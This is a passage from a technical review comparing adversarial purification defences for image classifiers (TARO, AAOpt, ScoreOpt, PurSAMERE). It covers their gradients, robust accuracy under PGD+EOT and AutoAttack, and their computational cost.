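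Although TARO minimises a loss, it works much like a method that follows the score. It treats the target as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient points from the target to the image, and each step moves the image towards a denoised version of itself. Because this gradient leaves out the part that passes through the denoiser, TARO has no term like tr(∇s) to separate peaks from saddles, and its average step can be zero at the midpoint between two images.

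*TARO* also tested the method with the full gradient of its loss, which adds information about curvature. Robust accuracy fell slightly, from 88.27% to 86.51% with two noise levels and from 88.57% to 87.13% with three, but these differences are within the variation between runs. This casts doubt on how much saddle points matter in practice, though the attack used one-step gradients and may have been too weak to reveal a benefit.

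AAOpt, an earlier method by TARO's developers (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2025, *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*), models the attack as well as the image. It adds a second learned term to the loss, which measures how much the difference between the input and the purified image resembles an adversarial perturbation. Training this term requires examples of attacks, so the defender has to predict the attack. TARO-2-AA combines AAOpt with TARO's two noise levels.

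The table gives robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit with a WideResNet-28-10. The PGD+EOT attack used 20 steps and differentiated through one step of the purifier. AutoAttack differentiated through the whole optimisation on 128 images.

| Purifier | PGD+EOT, one-step gradients | AutoAttack, full gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreOpt-O | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
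| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% |

AutoAttack is usually the weaker attack on random purifiers. TARO-2 loses 17 points to the full-gradient attack, and its lead over ScoreOpt-O disappears. The three-point gap between the two methods in the last column is only four images.

The ℓ2 results had already suggested that the PGD+EOT attack was too weak and missed many adversarial examples at the ℓ∞ limit. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, TARO-2 had only 69.21% robust accuracy, about 19 points less than at the ℓ∞ limit. ADP and DiffPure both do far better at the ℓ2 limit than at the ℓ∞ limit, which allows perturbations more than three times as long. This isn't proof, because each limit allows some perturbations that the other excludes. A penalty on disagreement between the fine and coarse estimates raised the ℓ2 result to 88.99%, but that figure also comes from one-step gradients.

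AAOpt and TARO-2-AA lost no robust accuracy under full gradients. They also did well against the smooth perturbations from *DiffBreak*, with 85.41% and 90.10% robust accuracy on 64 images per trial, compared with 0% for a DiffPure-style purifier. Their model of the perturbation may provide real protection, but both methods treat the networks' outputs as constants during purification. If the attacker's gradients also treat those outputs as constants, the attack becomes another form of BPDA. An independent attack would be especially useful because, under full gradients, the two methods are 11 and 13 points ahead of ScoreOpt-O, the next best in the table.

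### Cost, randomness and strength of attack

The next table compares the three approaches. Its last row gives the lowest robust accuracy that each approach's developers or later researchers report against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. For PurSAMERE, the row uses the result at the largest radius.

| | ScoreOpt | PurSAMERE | TARO-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per image | 5 to 20 in most tests | 232 | 20 in most tests |
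| Computation per step | Forward and backward passes | Eight forward and eight backward passes | Two forward passes |
| Derivatives of the network for an exact attack | Second | Second | First |
| Random noise | Fresh in each run | Fixed seeds | Fresh in each run |
| Classifier's training images | Clean | Clean and purified | Clean |
| Lowest robust accuracy | 64.96%, PGD+EOT with one-step gradients | 67.9%, BPDA | 71.09%, AutoAttack with full gradients |

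PurSAMERE is by far the slowest, with 1,856 forward passes and as many backward passes per image, compared with 200 forward passes for ADP. TARO-2 uses 40 forward passes and no backward passes, because it never differentiates the denoiser. *TARO* reports 1.38 seconds for TARO-2 and 1.16 seconds for ScoreOpt-O for five steps on a batch of 128 images.

TARO should also be the easiest of the three to attack with exact gradients, as long as the attacker's code restores the link between the image and the target. Its 20 steps, like ADP's steps, involve only first derivatives of the denoiser. Attacking PurSAMERE requires second derivatives through 232 steps, but because its seeds are fixed, the attacker doesn't have to average over noise, which would multiply the work by 20 or more.
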